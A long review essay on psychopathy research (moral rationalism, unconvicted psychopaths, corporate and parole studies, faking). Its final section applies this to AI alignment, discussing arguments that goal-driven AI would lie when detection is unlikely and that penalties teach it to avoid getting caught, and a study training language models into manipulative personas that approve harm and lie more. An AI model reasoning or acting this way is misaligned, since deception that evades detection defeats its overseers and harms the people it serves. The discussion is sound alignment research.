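Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, answers that psychopathic people are bad at practical reasoning, including about their own interests, so rationalists can explain their immorality as well as anyone. Much of the evidence in psychology fits this. Psychopathic people keep making choices that cost them money, and Cleckley's young woman threw away one good job after another. *Motivational Internalism and Normativity* argues that psychopathic people and patients with prefrontal damage often fail to act on their judgements about what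 would be good for them, and even about etiquette, so their problem may not be specific to morality. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also concludes that rationalism is compatible with the evidence.

This defense is better than redefining "rational", because it could turn out to be false. If poor reasoning makes people amoral, the coldest people should also be the worst at looking after themselves. But the checklist scores coldness and recklessness separately, and a person can score high on one and low on the other, as the invented prisoner B does.

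Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, thinks that rationalists should treat emotion as part of responding to reasons, instead of claiming that psychopathic people's main deficit is in reasoning ability. Coates draws on work by the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues, who found that patients with prefrontal damage make disastrous decisions although their intelligence is intact, apparently because possible losses no longer feel bad to them. A person who knows that a choice will ruin him and feels nothing about it does seem to fail to respond to a reason.

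Damasio's patients, though, were bad at protecting their own interests. Their difficulties suggest that rational people need feelings about their own future, but not that they must also be bothered by what happens to others. To defend the stronger claim, a rationalist would have to find something irrational in a person who fears his own losses, plans sensibly for his old age, and doesn't mind at all when someone else is hurt.

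## Psychopathic people without criminal records and how well screening detects them

Researchers have found most of their psychopathic participants in prisons, but a person who doesn't mind hurting others may never go to prison if he plans sensibly and protects his own interests. Psychologists use the term "successful psychopathy" for marked psychopathic traits in people who avoid conviction or do well in ordinary life. Avoiding conviction is much easier than doing well, and some of the research shows only that a person hasn't been caught.

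Psychopathic people without criminal records are hard to identify with Hare's checklist, the PCL-R, because someone who scores 0 on all five antisocial items needs the maximum score on the other fifteen to reach the cut-off of 30. Gao and Raine (2010) describe documented cases of businessmen, physicians and scientists who were egocentric, superficially charming and irresponsible but had no arrests or convictions. Cleckley thought such people had an incomplete form of the disorder.

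### How researchers find them

In the 1970s the psychologist Cathy Widom advertised for psychopaths in the classified section of a Boston counterculture newspaper. Without using the word "psychopath", she asked for charming, carefree, irresponsible people who were good at handling others (Widom, 1977, *Methodology for Studying Noninstitutionalized Psychopaths*). Twenty-three men and five women responded, and about 43 percent had a history of institutionalization. In a similar study by Belmore and Quinsey in 1994, 14 out of 15 did.

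Later advertisements did better. *An empirical investigation of psychopathy in a noninstitutionalized and noncriminal sample* (2006) recruited 54 people for a "personality study", again by describing psychopathic traits in flattering or neutral terms. They scored moderately high on the checklist, more for their personalities than for their behavior, and roughly 40 percent reported no contact with the criminal justice system. But advertisements attract people who recognize themselves in the description and have time to spare, and professionals with a reputation to protect, such as surgeons, are unlikely to reply.

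Adrian Raine and his colleagues recruited instead from temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles. Agency workers don't have to see themselves as charming or irresponsible to take part, so this method avoids one bias of advertisements. But people who drift from job to job are more likely to end up at an agency, and an unstable working life is itself a sign of psychopathy, so the method introduces another bias. The agencies are therefore a reasonable place to look for psychopathic people who have escaped conviction, but not for those with flourishing careers.

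Surveys of students or the public became more common as researchers came to see psychopathy as a matter of degree. According to Scientific American, this let them study people with mild traits instead of working only in prisons. But extreme cases are rare in the general population. Sanz-García and colleagues estimated a rate of 1.2 percent from versions of the checklist. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 adults would contain about 12 psychopaths. Researchers therefore tend to compare people with somewhat higher and lower questionnaire scores, and most of the "psychopathic" group are only mildly so. Who gets identified may also depend on the measure used. Lilienfeld (1994) noted that most measures of psychopathy agreed rather poorly with each other.

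### Three accounts of success

In 2006 the psychologists Jason Hall and Stephen Benning outlined three explanations of how people with psychopathic traits might stay out of trouble. The Association for Psychological Science describes a later review of much the same questions.

| Account | Why the person stays out of trouble | How he should compare with convicted psychopaths |
|---|---|---|
| Milder form | He has less of every psychopathic trait | The same abnormalities, but weaker |
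| Restraint | Intelligence, self-control or good parenting holds the traits in check | Equally strong traits, with some additional strength |
| Different mix | He has more of some traits, such as boldness, and less of others, such as recklessness | A different profile of traits, perhaps with different causes |

It is hard to tell from a person's life story which of these accounts is right, as the case of the Victorian explorer Richard Burton shows. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Burton was famous for telling untrue tales about himself, and Lykken thought he had a "talent for psychopathy". Other writers suggested that he might have become a criminal if his father had been a London butcher instead of an army colonel. This would fit the restraint account if his upbringing kept him in check. But Burton may have been bold and fond of tall stories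 without being callous.

The same doubt applies to the idea that successful psychopaths have a different mix of traits. Some researchers, including Donald Lynam, question whether boldness is part of psychopathy at all. If it isn't, a bold person with ordinary concern for others has been misclassified as psychopathic, and his success is not evidence about callousness. A successful psychopath is relevant to why some people fail to acquire moral values only if he is callous as well as bold.

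### Stress and self-control

Ishikawa and colleagues (2001), in *Autonomic stress reactivity and executive functions in successful and unsuccessful criminal psychopaths*, tested 13 "successful" psychopaths with no convictions, 16 psychopaths with convictions, and 26 controls, all recruited from the Los Angeles agencies. They measured how participants' bodies reacted while they prepared and gave a speech about their own faults. They also gave them a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, so the player has to notice and switch.

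The convicted psychopaths' hearts reacted less to the stress than the controls' did. The unconvicted psychopaths' hearts reacted more than the controls', and they sorted cards better than either other group. If the result is reliable, it is strong evidence against the milder-form account, because a milder version of the same problem should have put the unconvicted men between the convicted men and the controls. Boldness doesn't explain the result well either, since a bold person should find giving a speech less stressful than most people do. The restraint account fits best, since someone whose heart races at the prospect of trouble and who adapts quickly when circumstances change is probably harder to catch.

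If this is right, some of what researchers have learned about psychopaths by studying prisoners may only explain why some psychopaths get caught. Weak reactions to threats could make a callous person reckless enough to end up in prison without having caused his callousness. This would be a serious problem for Lykken's low-fear hypothesis, but 13 people are too few to establish it. The unconvicted psychopaths were also more likely to have grown up with a parent absent, so they are a poor example of people who became psychopathic despite an ordinary upbringing.

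A much larger study also supports the restraint account. In *What makes a "successful" psychopath?*, Lasko and Chester (2021) used seven years of data on 1,354 American adolescents who had committed serious offences. About every six months, the adolescents answered questions about their psychopathic traits, their control over impulses and aggression, and any new crimes. Lasko and Chester counted those who didn't reoffend as successful.

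Adolescents who started out more grandiose and manipulative gained self-control faster than the others. Ellwood (2021), in *Longitudinal study suggests greater impulse control separates 'successful' from 'unsuccessful' psychopaths*, reports that this link was nearly twice as strong for impulse control, and more than twice as strong for controlling aggression, among those who didn't reoffend as among those who did. Young (2020), in *"Successful" psychopaths learn to control their antisocial impulses*, reports that the pattern also held when the researchers changed how many offences counted as failure or measured success by school enrolment.

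Lasko and Chester acknowledge that psychopathic adolescents may end up with less self-control than their peers despite improving faster. Callous children can similarly improve in treatment and still finish worse off than others. As in the treatment studies, some of the change may come from extreme scores moving back towards the average.

The adolescents also reported their own self-control and crimes. A manipulative boy who learned to give researchers the answers they liked would seem to have more self-control and fewer offences, which is the pattern Lasko and Chester found. Court records of arrests would be a useful check. The finding concerned grandiosity and manipulation, so it is weaker evidence about adolescents whose main feature is a lack of concern for others.

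*Does Executive Functioning Moderate the Association Between Psychopathic Traits and Antisocial Behavior* (2025) measured self-control in 1,330 of the same adolescents with a performance test instead of self-reports. In part of the test, they had to name the ink color of a word that spelled a different color. Theft and other crimes for income were most frequent among adolescents who combined a reckless, rule-breaking lifestyle with poor scores. This contradicted the study's hypothesis that psychopathic adolescents with better scores would commit more crimes because planning helps in committing them. The study found no such combined effect for violence. Self-control therefore seems to restrain some kinds of crime, mainly in people who are reckless.

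Callous people who aren't reckless may need much less self-restraint to stay out of trouble. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* describes adolescents with consistently high CU traits but few conduct problems. They had low anxiety and seldom lashed out when provoked, and the study suggests they might be on a path to successful psychopathy. They resemble the many high-CU children in community surveys who have no diagnosis of conduct disorder. Their calmness contrasts with the strong stress reactions in Ishikawa's unconvicted group, so callous people may avoid trouble in more than one way.

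### Psychopathic managers

*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) provides the best-known evidence about psychopathic people with good careers. Paul Babiak, a consultant to seven American companies or American branches of global ones, studied 203 people whom the companies had chosen for management development programs. He watched them at work, met their supervisors, colleagues and subordinates, and scored each of the 203 on the PCL-R. He left out two items that didn't apply to managers, criminal versatility and breaking the conditions of release, and scaled up the total from the other 18, so that 27 points out of 36 counted as 30 out of 40.

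Four fifths of the managers scored between 0 and 3, while eight of them, or 3.9 percent, scored 30 or more. Babiak and his co-authors converted the scores to the scale of a shorter checklist to compare the managers with a sample of the general public. The managers' average was slightly lower than the public's, but 5.9 percent of managers reached the level for possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2 percent of the public.

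The companies had separately collected ratings of most of the managers from their colleagues and bosses. The table shows how each rating correlated with the total checklist score.

| What others rated | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | 0.33 |
| Strategic thinking | 0.30 |
| Creativity | 0.27 |
| Leadership skills | 0.04 |
| Overall performance | −0.41 |
| Management style | −0.49 |
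| Being a team player | −0.71 |

Managers who scored higher for psychopathy made a better impression as speakers and thinkers, but they were worse to work with and did their jobs less well. Even so, some of the highest scorers were on their companies' lists of future leaders. Babiak and his co-authors conclude that the people who decided on promotions gave more weight to these managers' presentation skills than to their poor results.

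This is plausible, but the correlations may exaggerate the contrast. Babiak scored every manager for psychopathy himself, partly from conversations with people who worked with them. If a colleague told him that a manager took credit for other people's work and then rated the manager low for teamwork, the same complaint affected both scores. How the companies chose people for the programs could also have created part of the pattern. If they picked employees who either performed well or seemed impressive, those with poor results would have needed to be especially impressive to get in. Charm and poor performance would then go together in the programs even if they were unrelated among all employees.

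The study also doesn't show that psychopathic traits help people rise in a company. Checklist scores were unrelated to a manager's rank (correlation 0.02) or to whether the company saw the manager as having high potential. Another article in The Psychologist wrongly says that high scorers tended to hold higher positions. The companies weren't entirely fooled by high scorers, either. They disciplined two of them, both of whom took legal action, although the two managers they dismissed for poor performance during the study had low scores.

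### How many executives are psychopaths

Only 21 of the 203 people ran a company or a division, so the 3.9 percent is not a rate for chief executives, though popular writers sometimes present it as one. Babiak and his co-authors don't mention any of those 21 when they list the positions of the highest scorers. The sample also wasn't random, because Babiak studied companies that had hired him and employees whom those companies had selected. Even if it had been random, with only eight people over the cut-off the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 percent.

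The Australian psychologist Nathan Brooks and his colleagues surveyed about 260 people in supply-chain management. In 2016 newspapers reported, based on this study, that one in five chief executives was a psychopath. Few of the people surveyed can have been chief executives, and a high score on a questionnaire isn't equivalent to a PCL-R score of 30.

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) is a better guide to psychopathy among leaders, though it doesn't estimate how many executives are psychopaths. It combined 92 studies to test whether people with psychopathic tendencies are more likely to become leaders and whether they lead well. In a summary for general readers, Landay and Harms say that such people were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders, and that their employees disliked them intensely. Marcus Credé told Medical Xpress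 (2018) that there was no evidence of executive suites full of psychopaths.

Landay and Harms see evidence of a double standard in the results. Psychopathic tendencies made men more likely to become leaders, whereas women with these tendencies were less likely to be seen as effective. If there is such a double standard, a psychopathic person's success depends partly on what other people will tolerate, which none of Hall and Benning's accounts emphasizes.

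A more recent meta-analysis, reported by Hedrih (2026) in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, also found that people with more psychopathic traits did their own tasks less well, helped out less and did more to harm the organization. The traits seem to help people more with getting hired than with doing the work.

*Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness* tested the three accounts against each other in two samples of leaders, one of 178 and one of 668. The leaders rated their own psychopathic traits, and one subordinate of each leader rated the leader's performance. Different traits had different effects, as the different-mix account predicts. There was little sign that a moderate amount of psychopathy was best, or that other strengths changed its effects. Landay and Harms, by contrast, saw some evidence that a moderate amount is best,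 because a leader with too little boldness may avoid hard decisions.

The evidence offers modest support for a different mix of traits. Almost any theory would allow boldness and callousness to affect a subordinate's opinion differently. And people who lead teams have already had some success, so comparing them with each other can't show why other people with similar traits went to prison.

### Parole decisions

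Parole boards can make more dangerous mistakes than companies that promote the wrong person. *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders* (Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson, 2009) examined the files of 310 men who had served time in Canadian federal prisons. Psychopathic men were about 2.5 times as likely as other men to be granted early release when they applied, but they reoffended at a higher rate once they were out.

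Porter and his colleagues had expected this, because they thought psychopathic men would perform convincingly. A board trying to release the safest prisoners should have approved fewer psychopathic applicants, so something evidently went wrong. Charm is the most natural explanation, but the researchers worked from files and didn't watch the hearings, so they couldn't prove it. Psychopathic men could also have been more persistent applicants, or better at collecting certificates from prison courses.

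The hearings are difficult for any board, because its members want to know whether a man feels remorse and he knows what a remorseful man would say. He has had years to prepare and badly wants to succeed, and nobody at the hearing can see how he behaves afterwards.

### Judging strangers from a few seconds of video

Strangers seem to notice psychopathic traits almost at once, which is surprising given the parole results. In 2009 Katherine Fowler, Scott Lilienfeld and Christopher Patrick showed 40 students clips from interviews with 96 prisoners. The clips lasted 20 seconds at most and contained no talk of crime. The students read a short description of psychopathy and rated how well each man fitted it.

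In a later analysis of 88 of the clips, the students' average ratings correlated at 0.23 with the men's total PCL-R scores and at 0.35 with their interpersonal and affective scores. These ratings were averaged over 40 people, which a job interviewer can't do. If scores follow a bell curve, the average rating would correctly pick out the more psychopathic of two randomly chosen prisoners about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Judging by how much the students disagreed with each other, a single student would be right about 54 percent of the time.

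The students did best with clips of 5 or 10 seconds and with clips that included a picture, according to the study's summary in *Would you know a psychopath if you saw one?* This may mean a psychopathic man's charm starts to work after about 20 seconds. But the difference was small, and 20 seconds is too short to show what happens over an hour or a year.

When other researchers coded the clips, the men with higher interpersonal and affective scores gestured more, used more angry words and smiled more often in a way that reached the eyes. All of these signs influenced the students. They also treated fluent speech as a sign of psychopathy, although it wasn't one in these men, so an interviewer looking for a smooth talker may suspect the wrong person.

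Psychopathic students seem to reveal their traits differently, through what they say. Manson, Gervais and Bryant (2018), in *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices*, showed 108 student judges clips of other students chatting for 90 seconds. When the judges could hear the words, their ratings matched the filmed students' self-reported psychopathic traits. Without the words, their ratings had no detectable accuracy, whereas Fowler's students did well with the sound off. Judges who were more trusting in general were worse at spotting the most psychopathic students.

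People who judge quickly also make many false accusations. In *Individual differences and rating errors in first impressions of psychopathy* (Gillen, Bergstrom and Forth, 2016), 67 students rated 22 female offenders from brief clips and tended to overestimate how dangerous they were. This mistake is sensible when someone meets a stranger in an alley, because running away from a harmless person does little harm, but it is a bad one for an employer or a court to make.

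These studies don't contradict the parole findings, because a rater who has read a description of psychopathy and has no decision to make is looking for warning signs. A parole board listens to a man explain how he has changed, and after an hour of good answers its members can easily dismiss a faint initial unease.

### Lying and faking

Psychopathic people may be better than others at faking emotions. Stephen Porter and his colleagues asked people to put on false expressions, such as a smile while looking at a sad picture. Those with more psychopathic traits showed fewer signs of their real feelings. This would make sense if they reacted less strongly to the pictures and so had less feeling to hide.

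Psychopathic people don't seem to be unusually good at lying in general. In 2007 Jessica Klaver and her colleagues found that offenders with more of the interpersonal traits hesitated, gestured and blinked more as they spoke, especially when they were lying. In a 1978 experiment by David Raskin and Robert Hare, some prisoners stole money as part of the study, and then all of them took a polygraph test, which measures bodily reactions to questions. The test caught psychopathic liars as easily as other liars. Polygraphs are unreliable and the prisoners had little to lose, but neither study suggests an extraordinary talent for lying. Psychopathic people may fool others mainly because they lie more often and are less embarrassed about it, and because most listeners aren't checking.

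People can hide psychopathic traits more easily on a questionnaire than in person, because the acceptable answer to an item such as whether they feel bad after hurting someone is obvious. In 2001, John Edens and his colleagues asked students to try to make a good impression while completing a psychopathy questionnaire, and the students easily lowered their scores.

Many people with psychopathic traits don't hide them when nothing is at stake. Respondents to the online survey by Foulkes and her colleagues freely reported that they enjoyed treating others badly. A 2013 meta-analysis by Ray and colleagues found that people who scored high on psychopathy questionnaires were, if anything, slightly less likely than others to present themselves as unusually virtuous. But this can't rule out successful faking, because a psychopathic person who faked well would also have scored low on the psychopathy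 questionnaire. Questionnaires are therefore reasonable for anonymous research but poor for hiring or parole decisions, where people have a reason to fake.

### What better screening would use

A short conversation or a questionnaire mostly tests whether people know what a decent person would say, so both work badly when people have something to gain. How they behaved when they didn't expect anyone to check is better evidence. PCL-R raters have some of this evidence in a prisoner's file, so if he describes a happy career, they can check his account against the record.

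For people without criminal records, the best available evidence probably comes from those who work under them or live with them. A manager may need to charm the board that promotes him only a few times a year, but charming subordinates every day is harder and gains him less. In Babiak's study, the rating most closely linked to psychopathy was being a poor team player, even though the managers had usually chosen their own raters. Babiak also observed people for long periods, sometimes up to two years. No study has directly compared these sources in people whom researchers had independently identified as psychopathic, so the case for relying on them is sensible but incomplete.

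Better evidence doesn't help if decision makers ignore it. The Canadian boards were deciding about men with long criminal files, and the companies had poor appraisals of managers they still regarded as future leaders. An organization could reduce this problem by scoring a candidate's records and subordinates' reports before the interview, and by deciding in advance how much an impressive interview can change the result.

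Even a test that identifies 80 percent of psychopathic people and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else would produce mostly false alarms in an ordinary workplace.

| Where the test is used | Psychopathic people per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicants, at the general rate of 1.2% | 12 | 10 | 99 | 9% |
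| Male prisoners, at 15.7% | 157 | 126 | 84 | 60% |

An employer who rejected everyone the test flagged would turn away about ten ordinary applicants for each psychopathic one. Employers would usually do better to act on conduct. If several subordinates independently report that a manager bullies them and takes credit for their work, the company has good reason to remove him from management, whether or not he is a psychopath.

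## What the case is said to show about artificial intelligence

A chatbot can usually say what a decent person would say. Some AI researchers see psychopathy as a warning about such systems, because it suggests that a mind can learn a great deal about people without coming to care about them. Steven Byrnes makes a detailed argument of this kind, based on his theory of social drives.

### Byrnes's argument from inborn rewards

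Byrnes starts from reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. Programmers write a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and the system learns to act in ways that score well. He thinks human brains learn in a similar way, except that the rule came from evolution. In *Social drives 1*, he distinguishes rewards, which make people dislike pain without being taught to, from desires, such as wanting world peace, which people acquire by learning what goes with reward.

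Besides Sympathy Reward, Byrnes considers Approval Reward important for morality. It makes people feel good when someone they like or admire thinks well of them, and bad when that person thinks badly of them.

These rewards can also work when nobody else is there. Someone who sees a big spider and shuts her eyes doesn't feel safe, because thinking about a nearby spider is similar enough to seeing one to be unpleasant too. Likewise, a girl alone with a forbidden toy may feel ashamed just from imagining her mother's face. Byrnes thinks most people have a great many such moments every day, and that these moments teach them to take pride in being honest or kind even when no one will find out.

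Byrnes thinks other people's happiness and approval are very weak rewards for one central type of sociopath, his usual word for a psychopathic person. In his theory, bodily arousal amplifies social rewards but not most others, so someone who is chronically under-aroused would enjoy food as much as anyone but get little from these social rewards. The evidence for this is mixed. Cold, manipulative offenders react somewhat less to threats, but the unconvicted psychopaths from the Los Angeles employment agencies had stronger heart reactions to stress than ordinary people. Foulkes's manipulative men seemed, if anything, to value approval, though Byrnes allows that a sociopath might seek it as a means to something else.

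Byrnes's argument about AI requires only that concern for others grows from some inborn reward, and that a reinforcement learner won't have this reward unless programmers write it in. He says nobody yet knows how to do that.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, published in February 2026, Byrnes applies this to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. An AI that could found companies or invent new sciences would need a way to find the rare actions that succeed. One way is to search for whatever achieves a goal. Byrnes thinks such a search is ruthless by default because it ignores everything the goal leaves out. If the goal is for a man to be happy, forcibly drugging him might achieve it. If the programmers penalize lying, the AI learns that it is bad to get caught lying.

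Suppose an AI gains 1 point from every lie and loses 10 points when its programmers catch it. On average, it gains by lying whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10 percent. A more capable AI would probably hide its lies better, so the same penalty would deter it less, just as scolding stops deterring some children once their parents leave the room.

Byrnes points out that reinforcement learners built before language models became dominant were often found exploiting loopholes in their instructions. This is good evidence that a system will pursue the goal its programmers wrote rather than the one they meant. It is weaker evidence about indifference to people, because exploiting a loophole in a video game doesn't hurt anyone.

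### Raising an AI like a child

*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that programmers couldn't solve the problem by bringing an AI up well. Kindness and lessons about the golden rule affect children because children's brains respond to them in particular ways. An AI in the same kindergarten would respond differently because it has a different design and origin.

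Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the limits of upbringing with the Soviet Union's failure to produce a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man". This is weak evidence, because Soviet citizens had plenty of reasons besides human nature to look after themselves. Callous children who grow up alongside ordinary siblings would be a better example, though Yudkowsky and Soares don't use it here. The two adults with prefrontal damage from infancy would also be a better example, because their good homes had little effect on them.

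Kochanska's research suggests that a fearless child can acquire a conscience through a warm relationship, so a learner who doesn't respond to one kind of upbringing may respond to another. But this second route also needs an inborn response, because the child must enjoy her mother's company. The findings therefore support the general claim that upbringing depends on something already in the learner, but they make it harder to say in advance what that must be.

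### Learning by imitating people

Language models begin by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, and then use those predictions to write, so they don't start as the kind of reinforcement learner that Byrnes fears. Most of the people who wrote this text care about others to some degree, so a good imitation of them should usually act as if it cares too. This is probably the best reply to Byrnes, and he accepts much of it. He agrees that an AI that gets its abilities by imitating people isn't ruthless by default, and thinks language models got nearly all their abilities this way.

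Yudkowsky and Soares put less weight on imitation, pointing out that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. This is true, but drunkenness requires alcohol, whereas kindness is partly a matter of what someone reliably does. If an AI kept helping people even when it could gain by harming them unobserved, its lack of feeling would matter little to the people it helped. The comparison is more worrying if the imitation might fail in situations unlike anything in human writing.

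Byrnes expects AI that learns by imitation to be replaced by something more powerful. People have much the same brains as their ancestors of 30,000 years ago, yet they invented writing, science and industry with nobody to copy. He thinks imitation can't take an AI that far beyond human data. An AI that could do the same would be worth a fortune, so he expects someone to build one eventually, either by inventing a new kind of AI or by changing language models so that they get their power from pursuing goals. He thinks either kind would be ruthless by default.

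In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks present models could never develop whole new sciences there. To do that, they would need to keep changing their weights, the internal numbers that store what a model has learned, and have some test of which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this test would amount to a goal, and that training on it would eventually dilute whatever niceness the models had picked up from human writing.

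Suppose each round of learning adds as much material as the original human writing. After 99 rounds, human writing would make up only 1 percent of everything the model had learned from. One reader replied that developers could keep training the model's character as it learned. If they devoted 5 percent of every round to this, character training would never fall much below 5 percent of the total. But nobody knows whether 5 percent would be enough, since a small part of the training can have a large effect or almost none.

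The same reader argued that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have. A kind scientist who solves a problem will often notice if the solution hurts someone, and this limits what she learns from her success. Another reader asked why an AI couldn't imitate the whole process by which people invent things, including the social instincts that guide it. Byrnes answered that a model could learn a difficult branch of mathematics, along with the usual mistakes, from the diaries of 1,000 people studying it, without learning how to create a new field.

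A reader also objected that reinforcement makes up a growing share of language model training. Byrnes cites papers that play down its role, but when developers have trained a model by both imitation and reinforcement, no one can tell from its achievements alone which kind of training produced them. If reinforcement produced many of them, Byrnes was wrong to credit nearly all of the models' abilities to imitation, and the change he fears has already begun. Ruthlessness wouldn't matter in every task, though, and Byrnes says he is happy for ruthless AI to play chess or design computer chips.

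### Tests of existing models

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) used human personality as a model for AI that behaves badly. The "dark triad" consists of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people strategically). The researchers first gave 318 people online questionnaires about these traits and empathy. Most also played gambling games, judged moral dilemmas, and chose whether to lie for gain.

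People with higher psychopathy scores reported less sympathy for others and more pleasure at their pain. A model using these reports, age and sex explained about 54 percent of the variation in psychopathy scores. None of the games, dilemmas or lies improved the prediction, so the result is mostly a link between two questionnaires about similar things. Lulla and her colleagues describe pleasure at others' suffering as the most central link between the three traits, but a lack of sympathy ranked higher in their own analysis.

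They then gave seven language models from 2024 and 2025 a small amount of extra training. For psychopathy, they trained each model to strongly agree or strongly disagree with the statements in a questionnaire, whichever answer was more psychopathic. They did the same for the other two traits, using as few as 36 statements. The table compares the trained models with the originals. The trait scores are on a five-point scale and come from a different questionnaire, which shared no items with the training.

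| Measure | Original models | Psychopathic training | Machiavellian training | Narcissistic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Approved harm that the benefits didn't justify | 22.3% | 50.2% | 54.0% | 40.3% |
| Approved harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 70.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Lies told, out of 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

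Models trained only to agree or disagree with statements about themselves also became more willing to approve of harm and to lie. Machiavellian training raised psychopathy scores more than psychopathic training did, and every kind of training produced its highest scores on Machiavellianism. The models seem to have learned to answer like a generally bad person rather than like a psychopath in particular.

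This weakens the imitation reply somewhat. Human writing depicts callous people as well as kind ones, and Lulla and colleagues think their training brought out characters that the models could already play. If so, a model learns many possible characters through imitation, and a few dozen examples can be enough to change which one it adopts.

The study can't show whether any of the models cared about anyone. They answered with numbers, nobody in the dilemmas was real, and a model lost nothing by choosing one answer over another. A person who strongly agrees that other people's pain doesn't bother him may be reporting a feeling, even if inaccurately, whereas a model trained to give this answer may have learned only which answers go together. Even the original models approved of unjustified harm in more than a fifth of their answers, which makes the dilemmas a doubtful measure of concern.

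Watching whether AI agents cheat when they could gain by it would reveal more about their behavior, but it wouldn't measure whether they care about others either. A model might rarely cheat because its developers consistently penalized cheating, just as a child may leave a toy alone only to avoid a scolding. Another might cheat often, but mainly on tasks where nobody would be hurt.

### Making regard for others automatic

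The online essay on psychopathy that led Byrnes to object to the word "deficit" also proposed requiring an AI to predict how each action would affect others, and to take this into account, before acting. The AI could not skip this step when other people's feelings were inconvenient. This remedy was based partly on Drayton's finding that psychopathic prisoners were less affected by a cartoon man's point of view.

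Forcing an AI to model people constantly would help if the problem were inattention, but someone can predict harm without minding it. The girl with the weak reaction always sees the boy's face and still takes the toy. The essay says that the predictions should influence what the AI does, but an AI could make them every time and give them almost no weight. Programmers would still have to decide how much other people's feelings should count and make sure that this weight survived further training. The constant modeling might also make the AI better at manipulating people.

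The essay adds that AI should learn from punishment as well as reward, because psychopathic people have done poorly on some tests of passive avoidance. This seems less useful, since most reinforcement learners treat a punishment as a negative reward and there is no obvious reason for them to learn less from it. The essay acknowledges that the human findings are hard to apply to current methods. If the main human problem is a weak reaction rather than slow learning, an AI that learns perfectly from its penalties could still be indifferent to everything the penalties leave out.

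### Giving an AI something to lose

Antonio Damasio, the neurologist who studied patients with prefrontal damage, has proposed giving AI a sense of its own vulnerability. Crable's University of Southern California article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes a 2019 paper in which Damasio and Kingson Man explained how this might work. Programmers would choose internal variables to represent the system's health and train it to keep them in balance. Undesired actions would upset the balance, and good ones would restore it.

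Damasio thinks an empathic AI must act as if harm to others were happening to itself. Developers have mostly trained AI to predict people's emotions and respond with suitable words, which Crable compares to the way sociopaths learn to perform sympathy. Lulla and her colleagues, citing Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023), worry that an AI that recognizes when people are vulnerable but shares none of their feelings could use this knowledge to manipulate them.

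The worry is reasonable, but vulnerability alone is a poor solution. Psychopathic people have bodies, can suffer and will die, and this hasn't made them care about anyone else. Vulnerability could give an AI a stake in its own health, but designers would still have to make people's suffering affect that health. If they do this by lowering the health variable whenever the AI does something undesirable, they create another penalty, which the AI may learn to avoid by not getting caught. Crable similarly argues that threatening to shut down an AI that breaks moral rules gives it a reason to evade detection.

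A 2016 study lends the proposal some support. It found that psychopathic people tolerate more pain, and that this insensitivity was associated with indifference to the pain of others. Perhaps a learner who barely minds its own pain has little basis for minding anyone else's. But this would show at most that vulnerability is necessary for empathy, not that it is enough, since many people who feel their own pain keenly are barely moved by other people's.

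### Designing social rewards

Byrnes would try to give AI something like the rewards he thinks make people kind. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* sets out his plan, which assumes that someone has already built a powerful AI that learns much as a brain does. He would include versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leave out two related human rewards, one for seeing enemies suffer and one for provoking them.

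Byrnes doesn't think sympathy would be safe on its own. An AI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward is meant to prevent this by leading the AI to take pride in being honest and respecting what people want. He thinks it is also why most of us wouldn't force a friend to be happy against her will.

Much of the essay is about how the plan could fail. The AI might not react to people as people, just as humans sometimes dehumanize each other, or it might waste effort on the welfare of teddy bears. Its wish for people to feel good might also slowly override its respect for their norms, for example by leading it to change them a little at a time. Byrnes argues that some strength of Sympathy Reward should fall between useless and overwhelming. He admits that this is little help without knowing what that strength is, and a middle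 setting might still produce behavior nobody wants.

Another doubt is whether human decency depends on the risk of exposure. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI might know that nobody could catch it. But Byrnes notices that he dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and that he readily disagrees with people who will think less of him for it. He therefore thinks pride in honesty can be more than fear of exposure, and could survive a great imbalance of power if designers set it up correctly.

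The details of this setup matter because an AI that wants a particular person's approval will probably find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest. Parole boards face a similar problem. Byrnes would rather start with an AI that dislikes feeling confused and enjoys understanding things. He hopes that this would combine with the social rewards to make it proud of finding the truth and sharing it, even when people don't want to hear it. He says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail," but it is still his favorite because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

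It is also unclear what he would be copying, because his account of the brain circuit behind these rewards is a sketch, and the groups of neurons in it are hypothetical. Psychopathy might eventually help to test the account, but the evidence so far doesn't show which reward is weak in psychopathic people, or that they all lack the same one.

### Caution in place of concern

A reader of Byrnes's plan suggested making AI risk-averse instead, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world, so people could pay it to cooperate regardless of what it cared about. This resembles Lykken's account of why ordinary children behave.

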